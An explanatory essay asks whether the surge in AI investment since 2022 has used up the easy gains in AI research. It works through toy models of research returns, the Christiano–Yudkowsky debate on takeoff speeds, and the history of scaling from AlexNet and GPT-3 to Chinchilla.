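# AI investment since 2022 and whether the easy gains in AI research are used up

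## What an easy gain is and how research effort is measured

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) has grown many times over since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model learns to predict the next word by training on a vast quantity of text, and it can use that ability to answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. Large language models need many chips, and companies have invested heavily in them. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly triple its budget for 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects figures on the industry. The number of people who work on AI has also grown.

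This growth raises the question of whether the easy gains in AI research are used up. Easy gains are discoveries that take little effort and change a lot, and the first people to enter a field tend to make them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might develop past human level, compares them to low-hanging fruit because the first ones come easily and keeping up the pace takes more and more effort. The paper considers this pattern likely in AI research too, but leaves open whether a slowdown has already begun, since AI systems may make research more efficient before the slowdown takes hold. The new money may have used up the easy gains, but it may equally have gone into data centres and left them unfound, or new ones may have kept appearing.

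An *easy gain* is an improvement in AI that takes little money and work to find and test compared with its effect. A field is *underinvested* if, given what people knew at the time, one more dollar or researcher would have returned clearly more than it cost. It is *saturated* once its researchers have taken most of the easy gains they can see, so that the next ones take more money and work. *Replenishment* is the appearance of new easy gains because an earlier advance made them possible. The definition of underinvestment depends on what people knew at the time because almost any old field looks underinvested in hindsight, when we have forgotten the ideas that failed.

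### How a language model gets better

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, lists three inputs to progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute means computing resources, chiefly chips and the time they run. The amount used by the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, while training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. *Scaling* means adding compute and data while keeping largely the same methods.

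A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define *algorithmic efficiency* as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. They estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training compute required to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a little over 2.5-fold a year.

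Finding such a method is mostly trial and error. Researchers test an idea, such as a different order for the training data or a different internal layout for the model, by training one small model with the change and one without it. If the change helps, they try it again at a larger size. The computing power used in these trials is *experimental compute*. After these trials, the developer launches the final training run, which produces the named model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs account for 10 to 23 per cent of research and development compute spending at the three companies they examined. Running a finished model, for customers or for research, is *inference*.

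### Which money counts

Headlines about AI spending usually quote *capital expenditure* (capex), which is what a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. A laboratory's budget is different because many laboratories rent their compute. Epoch AI therefore records each developer's annual spending on compute separately from the upfront cost of building a data centre. Some of the new capacity also serves users other than the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google, for example, also uses its chips for cloud customers and for recommender systems, which pick what a user sees next.

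Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how widely the figures can differ. Its contracts for computing capacity total roughly $800 billion through 2036, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its entire compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Even this last figure overstates research spending, because it includes the final training runs.

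*Research effort* means the people, experimental compute and other inputs that go into finding improvements. Adding them up is awkward, because a researcher and an hour on a chip have no common unit. Cunningham and colleagues use money to weigh them:

growth of research effort = the sum, over all inputs, of (the input's share of research spending × the input's growth rate)

The inputs are human researchers, experimental compute and the inference that researchers use in their own work, for example when AI agents write their code. Each input's weight is its share of the laboratory's spending. The reasoning is that a sensible laboratory buys more of each input until the last dollar spent on each is equally useful, so an input's share of spending reflects how much it matters to the result.

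Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its research money on staff and two thirds on experimental compute, and in one year doubles the staff and quadruples the compute. The growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale, so research effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/3) × 4^(2/3), or about 3.2. Now suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in the same year. The *return to research effort* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, here ln 3 ÷ ln 3.2, or about 0.95. (Strictly, the ratio measures the return only while efficiency grows at a steady pace.)

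The real data are much worse than the invented ones. Epoch AI warns that its staff counts aren't comparable across companies, because many OpenAI employees do support jobs whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on the amount of inference that laboratories use for research. One could measure total research spending, adjusted for prices, instead of the separate inputs, but no existing price index fits an activity in which compute rapidly gets cheaper and wages do not.

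### Ten ideas and a tenfold budget

In a simple model, a research field has ten ideas to try. Each has a cost, the price of finding and testing it, and a gain, the value of the training compute it will save. Researchers know both numbers. They start with the idea that offers the largest gain per dollar and work down the list until the money runs out.

| Idea | Cost ($ million) | Gain ($ million) | Gain per dollar | Within a $10 million budget? | Within a $100 million budget? |
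|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 40 | yes | yes |
| B | 2 | 50 | 25 | yes | yes |
| C | 3 | 45 | 15 | yes | yes |
| D | 4 | 40 | 10 | yes | yes |
| E | 8 | 48 | 6 | no | yes |
| F | 12 | 48 | 4 | no | yes |
| G | 20 | 60 | 3 | no | yes |
| H | 50 | 100 | 2 | no | yes |
| I | 80 | 80 | 1 | no | no |
| J | 150 | 75 | 0.5 | no | no |

With $10 million, the field funds ideas A to D, all the ideas that return at least ten times their cost, and gains $175 million. The field is plainly underinvested, because everyone can see that idea E would turn $8 million into $48 million but nobody has the money to fund it.

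With ten times the budget, the field funds every project that returns at least twice its cost, A to H. The total gain is $431 million, about two and a half times the gain from the original budget. The field is now saturated, because the only projects left are I, which returns exactly its cost, and J, which loses half. The money wasn't wasted, since even H returned double its cost. But a clever newcomer with $4 million will find no profitable project left, while the same sum once paid for both A and C.

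All of this rests on assumptions that one can change.

**Some ideas go unseen.** Suppose nobody in the field can see B and F, perhaps because everybody learned the same methods from the same few teachers. The field has $100 million, spends $86 million on the six other ideas that return at least $2 for every $1 spent, and finds nothing else worth funding. The remaining $14 million would have covered the cost of B and F, which would have added $98 million. By the definitions above, this field is saturated and is not underinvested, since nobody knew what the money could buy. More of the same researchers would not help. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) suspect that something similar happens in actual research. In 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, they found that attention narrowed sharply after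 2017, when researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They measured how unevenly papers were spread across keywords, which shows where research is concentrated but can't establish that there are cheap ideas elsewhere.

**Most of the money goes into data centres.** Suppose B and F are visible again, and $82 million of the $100 million goes into data centres for customers. The remaining $18 million pays for A to E and gains $223 million. F, G and H stay on the list unfunded, though they would gain four, three and two dollars for each dollar spent. Someone who looked only at total spending would wrongly expect a saturated field. The example separates the two kinds of spending too cleanly, though, because big computers can make ideas more valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many efficiency gains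 depend on scale. Developers at the largest scale have seen gains of tens of thousands of times, while small ones have seen progress closer to what better hardware alone would give. If so, the $82 million also raises some of the numbers in the gain column, and a limit on building data centres would slow the search for ideas as well.

**Each idea reveals another.** In this case, search again gets the full $100 million, and every idea the field takes uncovers a new one with the same cost and half the gain. For simplicity, the new ideas appear only after the field has finished A to H. The successors of A to D together cost $10 million and gain $87.5 million, or 8.75 for each dollar. That is half the originals' return and far more than idea I offers. The next three rounds return about 4.4, 2.2 and 1.1 for each dollar, so a field that looked finished has several good rounds left.

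The assumption that each successor is half as good as its parent is debatable. If each were as good as its parent, the field would never saturate, and if each were better, progress would speed up without new money. Cunningham and colleagues express the same possibilities with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which past achievements can make the next improvement harder or easier. In that model, progress accelerates by itself only if a 1 per cent increase in the stock of ideas raises the flow of new ones by more than 1 per cent, with the number of researchers held constant. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have measured an effect well below 1 per cent.

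Lower costs can also replenish easy gains. If AI agents cut the cost of testing by three quarters, idea I would cost $20 million instead of $80 million and return four dollars for every dollar spent, even though nobody had come up with a new idea.

### Three answers and what they predict

If researchers can see every idea, the money goes into research, and ideas don't uncover further ideas, then researchers have *used up* the easy gains. If they can't see some ideas, or if the money goes into buildings, they have *missed* them. If ideas uncover further ideas, new gains have *replaced* the old ones. Since 2022 is recent and nobody has a full list of the ideas that exist, the way to choose between these answers is to ask what later data would show if each were true.

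If researchers have used up the easy gains, research effort should grow faster than algorithmic efficiency by a widening margin, so that the return to research effort falls year after year. Each successful idea should take more compute and more people than the one before, and large results should come mainly from large budgets. A falling return is weak evidence by itself, because increasing research effort quickly can also lower the return. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual explanation for rising difficulty, that people find the easy ideas first. It also conservatively estimates that a hundredfold increase in research effort within a year would speed up research only about thirtyfold. One possible reason is that later recruits are less able. A boom would therefore lower the return for a while even if the easy ideas had not been used up. If depletion is the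 cause, the return should keep falling after spending steadies.

If researchers have missed easy gains, a small team or an outsider with a modest budget should occasionally produce a large improvement using tools that had existed for years. Neglected lines of research should produce unusually large gains once they are funded. If the gains were missed because money went to buildings instead of research, researchers should also have promising, well-understood experiments waiting for chips, and research budgets should have grown much less than capital spending.

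Under both replacement and neglect, researchers should make some large discoveries with little effort, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ in whether the discovery could have come earlier. Suppose a small team finds a useful trick with little effort in 2025. If the trick works just as well on a model from 2019, researchers missed it for six years. If it works only on models as capable as those of 2024, an earlier advance made it possible. Under replacement, such discoveries should therefore cluster after major advances, and the return to research effort should stay roughly steady as effort grows.

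Easy gains may also come in cycles. Lu and colleagues treat each noun that recurs in paper abstracts as an idea and count the ideas in circulation. On their count, the breakthroughs in image recognition in 2012 and with the Transformer in 2017 each raised the number of ideas the field could sustain, and a steeper fall followed the second than the first. They see the start of another downturn after 2022, though they concede that the data are too thin for a definite claim. Nouns are also a rough measure of ideas, and a rougher one of gains, since a word can drop out of abstracts once everyone takes the method for granted. If Lu and colleagues are right, easy gains should be plentiful for a few years after a breakthrough and scarce later in the cycle, so the result of a single-year study could depend on the year it covers.

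## The argument that heavy investment uses up large gains

One argument that heavy investment uses up easy gains predates ChatGPT. In *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would transform the economy over several years rather than in one sudden leap. As a test, he forecast that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a leap with little warning, went through the essay section by section in September 2021, and the two then debated it in a long online chat. Investment was not their main subject, but Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to it repeatedly. Christiano's forecast depends on the general claim that once people spend heavily on a technology, they soon find the big, easy improvements.

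### Christiano's premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Large jumps happen mostly in fields where few people are trying.
2. A field where improvements are valuable attracts money and people.
3. People in a well-funded field take the cheap improvements first.

Christiano concludes that progress becomes gradual as investment rises. Researchers keep finding improvements, but each one is small compared with all the earlier work.

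He expects the money to arrive because investors should not leave a profitable opportunity open for long. If it pays to raise a large sum today to train a very powerful AI, it should have paid someone to raise half as much six months earlier and train a somewhat weaker one, which would have earned huge profits in the meantime.

Yudkowsky tested the premise about easy improvements by describing an AI system that doesn't work until somebody tells its builders about one trick. His example was batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a neural network within a steady range during training. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but said it doesn't happen to the best systems in the world, because their builders have already "picked the low hanging fruit".

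A small formula shows how the premises fit together. Assume that every doubling of the total effort spent on a problem improves the result by the same amount, k. Then:

gain from a new project = k × log₂((past effort + new effort) ÷ past effort)

Suppose each doubling of total research effort adds 200 points on some scale of performance, and a new team puts 30 person-years into the problem. If earlier researchers spent 10 person-years, total effort doubles twice, from 10 to 40, and the team gains 400 points. If they spent 10,000 person-years, the same 30 add less than one point. These numbers are invented, and the true relation may have another shape.

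Gradual progress can still be fast. An industry that multiplies its total effort by sixteen within a few years doubles it four times and gains 800 points, however much work it had done before. The only thing lost is the chance for a small team to gain 400 points with 30 person-years of work. Christiano expected AI progress to speed up, because he thought AI systems would at some point double the pace of AI research and then double it again in less time.

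The argument also allows for lucky exceptions. Christiano said that he would be surprised if research spending produced something worth far more than it cost, but not by a tenfold return in a case picked because it worked well. A single cheap success therefore doesn't refute him. That would take evidence that a whole group of projects, including the failures, returned much more than it cost.

### The jump in computer Go

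Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Yudkowsky thinks that people who expected smooth progress should have been astonished. Christiano's answer is that a jump was possible in Go because hardly anybody had been working on it. He went through the numbers a week later, in a second discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. (Ajeya Cotra is a researcher who forecasts AI progress.)

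By his account, Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. Players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. In 2012 the best programs played like strong amateurs. Four years later, the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger, and one of those stones came from using more computing power while playing. On this measure it was barely ahead of the trend.

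The larger break came with AlphaGo's successor, which Christiano calls AlphaZero. He put it about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware, and a little more because games that a program plays against itself exaggerate the differences between strong versions, which left seven to nine years. He finally settled on about ten, and admitted that this was a lot more than the five he had begun with.

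He explains the jump by the "extremely little investment in playing better go" before DeepMind arrived. A single programmer had been able to set the record, and then a large team brought far more engineering and computing power. In the formula, past effort was tiny and new effort was large. Programmers had put much more work into chess than into Go, and chess programs improved more smoothly, which fits the same argument.

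Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen a measure in hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable. He doubted the amateur rank of the 2012 programs and thought that going from there to the top professional level in four years was an enormous leap in any unit. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that one stone on it represented a fixed difference in Elo.

That reply deals with the worry about hindsight, but the evidence has other weaknesses. Christiano worked out the figures during a chat and asked anyone who knew more to correct him. Neither man gave a figure for what DeepMind spent on Go or what others had spent before it. So the case supports the claim that a sudden rise in effort can cause a jump in a neglected field, but we can't use it to work out how neglected the field must be or how large a jump to expect from a given amount of money.

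### Yudkowsky's objections

**A precursor might contain 19 of the 20 ideas in its successor and achieve almost nothing.** Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo added only a few new ideas to existing methods and still broke the trend in Go. Nobody released a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of its ideas and attracted a tenth of its transactions. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each round of fissions sets off 0.999 times as many in the next, and grows without limit if the figure is 1.001. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, which has nearly all the machinery of a human brain but has never come close to building a spaceship.

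Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies try to make their systems useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the dispute, illustrates his point with a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. Its sales leap once it creates one, but only because management had overlooked something obvious for years. Christiano thinks competing AI companies don't make this kind of mistake with abilities that customers want.

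The precursor objection is stronger against the idea that investment uses up easy gains than against the forecast of gradual change. If researchers already have 19 of the ideas, finding the last one may be cheap and its effect very large. In that case, investors created new easy gains by paying for the 19. Christiano can answer this only if many rival teams have the same 19 ideas and are looking for the last one, so that somebody finds it early, in a weak form. He predicts this for AI, but he has no reason to predict it for a problem that only one laboratory is working on.

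Yudkowsky argues that investment is itself abrupt. Christiano imagines investors putting a little money into a weak system, then more into a better one. Yudkowsky objects that a slightly weaker system may not produce the exciting result that persuades a company's board to spend $100 million, in which case the money comes all at once, after the discovery. He adds that even financial markets react late, although they have far more participants than AI research and are much easier to enter. For example, he had read about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, weeks before the markets dipped over them.

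On Evergrande, Christiano noted that the market had fallen 1.5 per cent between a Friday and the following Tuesday, after drifting down 2.5 per cent over the previous two weeks, and left readers to draw their own lesson. Yudkowsky called a move of that size noise and said he had meant the wider swings around the company. The example settles little, but Christiano also made a more useful concession, that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if people went from spending $100 billion on AI research in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. His argument therefore depends on investment rising smoothly, which might not happen even if his other premises are true.

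But a sudden increase in spending may use up the cheap ideas quickly. In the formula, a large rise in total effort produces a burst of gains while researchers work through ideas that nobody could previously afford to pursue. Christiano should therefore expect large discoveries in the first years of a boom if the money arrived quickly. They would count against his view only if they were still frequent and cheap long after spending had levelled off.

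**Decision makers miss things.** Yudkowsky argues that there are still what the investor Peter Thiel calls "secrets", facts that people could discover but few know. He says Christiano can be right only if nobody can spend $1 billion on the path that leads to powerful AI before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. Every promising path would have to be known and already have investors. He thinks the history of technology looks nothing like this, and that many advances happen where too little is invested for two teams to try the same thing. For example, no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was trying to build a system like AlphaGo, while other companies were investing billions in better software.

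Christiano answered that large jumps become much rarer as a technology becomes important, because more people care about it. In his view, inventions start small and have grown into industries by the time they have a big effect. He saw AI moving in that direction by 2021, with fewer big surprises and more innovations that helped about as much as making a model modestly larger. He also asked Yudkowsky for an example, other than nuclear weapons, of a technology that had arrived with the sudden impact Yudkowsky was describing.

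Christiano himself gave an example that fits poorly with the premise that valuable fields attract effort. He believed that Nvidia was selling its AI chips at ten times what they cost to make, and he had expected Google to compete for that business more aggressively. He said he had been wrong about this, though he knew few details. He thought Nvidia led because it had sold too few chips in the past for rivals to bother competing. If so, investment does come eventually, but an opportunity that many people can see may stay open for years.

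More historical examples can't settle the dispute, since both men could keep finding ones that suit them. Astral Codex Ten calls this "reference class tennis", in which one player serves the Industrial Revolution and the other returns the atomic bomb. Christiano believes he hasn't handpicked his examples, because he has looked at all the cases he could find. Yudkowsky thinks people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. Christiano wasn't certain of his own side, and according to the same summary he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

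### Where does a field end?

Yudkowsky's remark about software raises a problem with the word "field", which readers of the published exchange pursued further. Few people worked on Go, but a great many worked on software, so AlphaGo could be counted as a jump in a neglected field, as Christiano says, or in a crowded one.

The amount of past effort in the formula depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. Suppose earlier programmers put 10 person-years into Go and 10,000 into related software. If the field is Go alone, the formula gives a new team of 30 person-years a gain of 400 points. If the field also includes the related software, the gain is less than a point. If one may choose the boundary after seeing the result, no result can refute the argument, because any surprising success can be treated as the only project in its own tiny field.

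Whether the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, the Flyer, fits Christiano's argument depends on how the field is defined. Few people were working on powered flight, so if that is the field, it was neglected, and Christiano would expect a jump. But companies were spending heavily on trains, ships and the first motor cars, so if the field is transport, it was crowded, and the Flyer looks like a counterexample.

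Christiano avoids this problem by defining the field by what people want done, and asking whether earlier systems could already do practically the same thing as the new one. The first aeroplane, the Wright Flyer, was far worse than a train for travelling between cities, so transport as a whole saw no sudden jump. In a discussion of this case with colleagues, Christiano argued that inventors had to make the Flyer much better before it mattered, that flying became an industry while they did so, and that so few people had been working on it because it was useless at first.

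The forecast of gradual change therefore still holds, but this does not show that investment in transport had used up the easy gains. The Wright brothers, on a small budget, found something that the rest of a crowded field had neglected. Later engineers spent vastly more to make aeroplanes useful, so the brothers should not get credit for the whole effect of aviation. But the first step was cheap, and heavy spending on trains had not made it harder. A field can improve smoothly and still contain neglected ideas with large long-run effects.

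The atomic bomb, by contrast, was a huge change produced by a small share of the money in a crowded field. Yudkowsky remarked that some graph could surely make even nuclear weapons look like business as usual, for instance one that divides the destruction by the whole industry's spending. In reply, Christiano estimated that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, took a couple of per cent of total spending on munitions, and that the United States accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's. That couple of per cent was still tens of billions of dollars, so the gain was not easy, and Christiano thinks it no coincidence that the country that spent the most on weapons made the discovery. He also estimated that the bomb would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more before it clearly improved on ordinary weapons per dollar spent.

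For AI since 2022, it is sensible to define the field in several ways before looking at the results, and to count the effort spent on AI as a whole, on language models, and on a particular method, such as a way of ordering training data. If small teams keep making large gains with methods that hardly anybody else has tried, while language models as a whole improve smoothly, Christiano would be right about the smoothness, but easy gains would remain for people who try unusual methods.

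### What has to be true of the money

Heavy investment can use up easy gains only if the money funds the search for improvements. In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and about $10 billion on AI research. By those figures, adding the two would overstate the effort going into better AI methods elevenfold. His premises concern spending on AI research, so checking them requires figures for research effort, not capital expenditure.

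**Researchers also have to test different ideas.** Otherwise, 10,000 person-years of work count as fewer than 10,000 in the formula. If a thousand researchers run nearly the same experiment, the field learns little more than it would from one careful team. Useful evidence would include the range of topics that researchers work on, and how often large results come from lines of work that most laboratories ignored. Counts of staff and papers can't settle whether researchers are testing different ideas. Lu and colleagues found that attention in computer science narrowed after 2017, which is a warning that researchers may be duplicating work, but attention would also narrow if they had correctly judged the other topics to be poor.

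Finally, **the people who find improvements have to profit from them**, or investors have no reason to fund the search. Yudkowsky noted that if several companies sell similar AI products, competition may push their earnings far below the value of what they produce. A method that rivals can copy within months may be very valuable to the industry but worth little to the company that paid for the experiments, so even well-informed investors would not fund it. Evidence on this would include how long a laboratory keeps its lead after a discovery, and whether ideas that are hard to keep secret attract less money than equally useful ones that their finders can protect.

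## Was AI research underfunded before 2020?

If Christiano is right that heavy investment uses up the easy improvements, many should have remained before 2020, because nobody was spending much on the largest AI experiments. People who call the field underfunded in those years can mean that companies spent little, that the money earned a high return, or that the return was predictable from the facts available at the time. Only a predictable return would show that companies should have spent more. A small investment can also earn a high return by luck, as a winning lottery ticket does, and that gives no reason to have bought more tickets.

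### What the leading models cost

In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, a neural network that clearly beat earlier methods at recognising objects in photographs. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting its *parameters*, a large set of numbers. The student trained AlexNet on two gaming chips that cost about $500 each. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, puts the price of the whole computer at about $1,500 in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020).

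*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the compute used in the final training runs of 123 notable systems. Compute per run doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few companies also trained systems that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others.

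GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs a million billion calculations a second for a day. OpenAI had estimated 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Sevilla and colleagues cite another analyst who estimated that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. By either estimate, DeepMind had used at least half as much compute on a Go program three years before GPT-3.

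GPT-3 was cheap to develop. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, used up about $4 million of the value of OpenAI's chips and other hardware. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total development cost of the four models studied, so with staff and electricity GPT-3 probably cost $6 million to $9 million. The hardware estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, was $90 million.

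Several companies could easily have paid for GPT-3. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending about $17 billion on research and development in 2017 and $26 billion in 2019. DeepMind alone had expenses of about $440 million in 2017, enough to pay for GPT-3 about fifty times. OpenAI had much less money and spent about $8 million on cloud computing that year. So the richest laboratories, at least, were not short of money for AI research in 2017, but they spent little on training any one language model.

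### What the scaling bets returned

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, made large language models more practical. Earlier networks usually processed a sentence one word at a time, while a Transformer can process all the words at once during training, so many chips can share the work. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018, for GPT-2 in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and later for GPT-3 with 175 billion. GPT-3 could translate, unscramble anagrams and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text.

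A few months before GPT-3, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many smaller models and measured the *loss*, a number that is high when a model predicts text badly and low when it predicts well. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added compute, data and parameters. OpenAI found the same pattern in the GPT-3 family:

loss = 2.57 × (compute in petaflop/s-days)^(−0.048)

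Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly a tenth (a factor of 10^(−0.048), or about 0.9), which is a small gain for ten times the money. But a laboratory that knows the curve can train cheap models and extrapolate from them to estimate how well an expensive model will predict text before paying for it.

Kaplan and colleagues were wrong to advise developers to use most of any extra compute for a bigger model and only a little for more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two per parameter. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which had four times as many parameters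 and had used about the same compute.

Training a Transformer takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens calculations, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10²³. Under the 20-to-1 rule, OpenAI could have used the same number of calculations to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. That model would have predicted text better and cost less than a third as much to run.

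Leading laboratories missed this easy gain for two years. Hoffmann and colleagues had to train hundreds of models to find it, but each was far smaller than Gopher. The laboratories that missed it already believed in scaling and had the chips to check the balance between model size and training data, but they did not test every assumption about how to train a large model.

Both formulas are now out of date. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen's follow-up essay, predicted that parameter counts would stop rising once developers absorbed the Chinchilla result, and that Google's PaLM would be the peak for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many developers then turned to designs that use only some parameters at a time. They also trained small models on far more data than the 20-to-1 rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained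 its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Developers have since spent heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and on letting models reason at length before they answer. The formulas cover only text prediction, so developers can't use them to decide how much to spend on either.

The returns on the early spending were therefore high. A few million dollars paid for GPT-3, which led to ChatGPT and the revenue that followed. But few people expected such returns in May 2020. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* recalls that many researchers called the GPT-3 paper disappointing and thought it absurd to train a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on tests.

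### The case that people could have known

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argues that experts had no excuse for dismissing the idea that simple neural networks become steadily more capable as developers train larger ones on more data. He thinks the evidence had been accumulating in public. Since 2001, language researchers had shown that methods that do worse than others on small datasets can do better on large ones, and in 2017 researchers at Baidu, a Chinese internet company, published an early study of scaling. Critics dismissed each new example OpenAI released, from game-playing programs to GPT-2.

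Branwen lists some people who did foresee it, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Ilya Sutskever, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. In 1998 Moravec predicted that AI would speed up once researchers could afford enough computing power. He expected affordable machines to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and to rival a human in the 2020s.

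Branwen argues that richer laboratories had the money and chips but held back because they lacked belief. Of Google's two AI laboratories, he describes Google Brain as too focused on practical products, and says DeepMind wanted to discover the right algorithms one at a time, as if rebuilding a brain module by module, and to scale each after it worked. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the ideas were all there and that people lacked data, compute and conviction. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, no other developer had released a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters.

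*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* continued the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Carl Shulman, an AI forecasting researcher, counted the failure to scale neural networks as far as available funding allowed among the ordinary blunders of history. Ajeya Cotra noted that Christiano and Amodei had expected GPT-3 to work, and that OpenAI's scaling laws had predicted its performance. Yudkowsky accepted GPT-3 as noticeable evidence for Christiano and Amodei's view, but warned that people who bet on a trend continuing gain a little each time it does and lose much more when it breaks.

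These predictions are less useful to an investor than they look. Kaplan and colleagues published their curves only months before GPT-3, so the curves show that its loss was predictable in early 2020 but are not evidence about 2015. Moravec forecast when computers would be powerful enough, but not which program to run on them. Branwen says he knows of nobody who predicted, with numbers, that such abilities would appear where they did. He had thought the curves might already be bending, and that by 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify.

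Customers also don't pay for a lower loss in itself. A lower loss means better prediction, but the formula can't be used to work out the loss at which a model can write a working program. When Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt, Shulman replied that people's impressions of how sensible a model seems had tracked these measures closely. That helps, but an investor in 2017 would also have needed to know how sensible a model must be before anyone would buy it.

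### Hindsight and the bets that failed

The early believers in scaling are well known because scaling worked. Branwen estimates that in 2010, everyone who really believed in deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) could have fit in a moderately sized conference room. Other small groups believed just as firmly in other ideas. He mentions several elegant theories of universal intelligence that can solve any problem in theory but would need computers larger than the universe. A funder who backed every small, confident group would have paid for many failures.

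Money went into such failures too. For years, researchers used large amounts of compute on neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of network designs to find a good one. Branwen was once keen on it, but in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he calls it a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. He also describes papers that had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lacked the compute to make it work. Their methods performed worse than older ones with small adjustments, so someone judging by results at the time would have dropped the right idea.

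The return on a successful approach also has to cover the failures. Suppose a funder in 2015 gives $10 million to each of 20 approaches and only scaling succeeds. Scaling must return $200 million, twenty times its own cost, for the programme to break even. If it returns $1 billion, the programme still earns five times its cost. A fair test of whether AI research was underfunded would need a list of everything that looked promising in 2015 and what each item earned, and neither Branwen nor Shulman offers one.

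Branwen answers the charge of hindsight by saying that the sceptics had the same chance to make predictions. Prominent researchers said in 2014, 2015 and 2016 that simply adding compute could not work, and he complains that they gave no numbers and rarely admitted their mistake. He also criticises Neil Thompson and colleagues, who concluded in 2020 that growing compute requirements were making progress unaffordable, for inferring their trend from results scattered across many papers, whereas Kaplan and colleagues ran controlled experiments. The criticism is fair, but bad arguments against scaling don't show that a good argument for it was available in 2015.

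### Was it better to wait?

Chips get cheaper, so a laboratory that waits can buy the same training run for less. Cottier and colleagues assume that AI chip performance per dollar grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 1.38. At that rate, the same money buys about 2.6 times as much compute after three years.

Better methods strengthen the case for waiting. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019), a paper on a language model that needs little hardware, gives the rule of thumb that what takes a cluster one year takes a consumer machine the next. The paper's explanation is that people usually find much more efficient ways to do something once they know it is possible. But somebody has to build the expensive version first to show that it is possible. If every laboratory waits, the more efficient methods may never be found.

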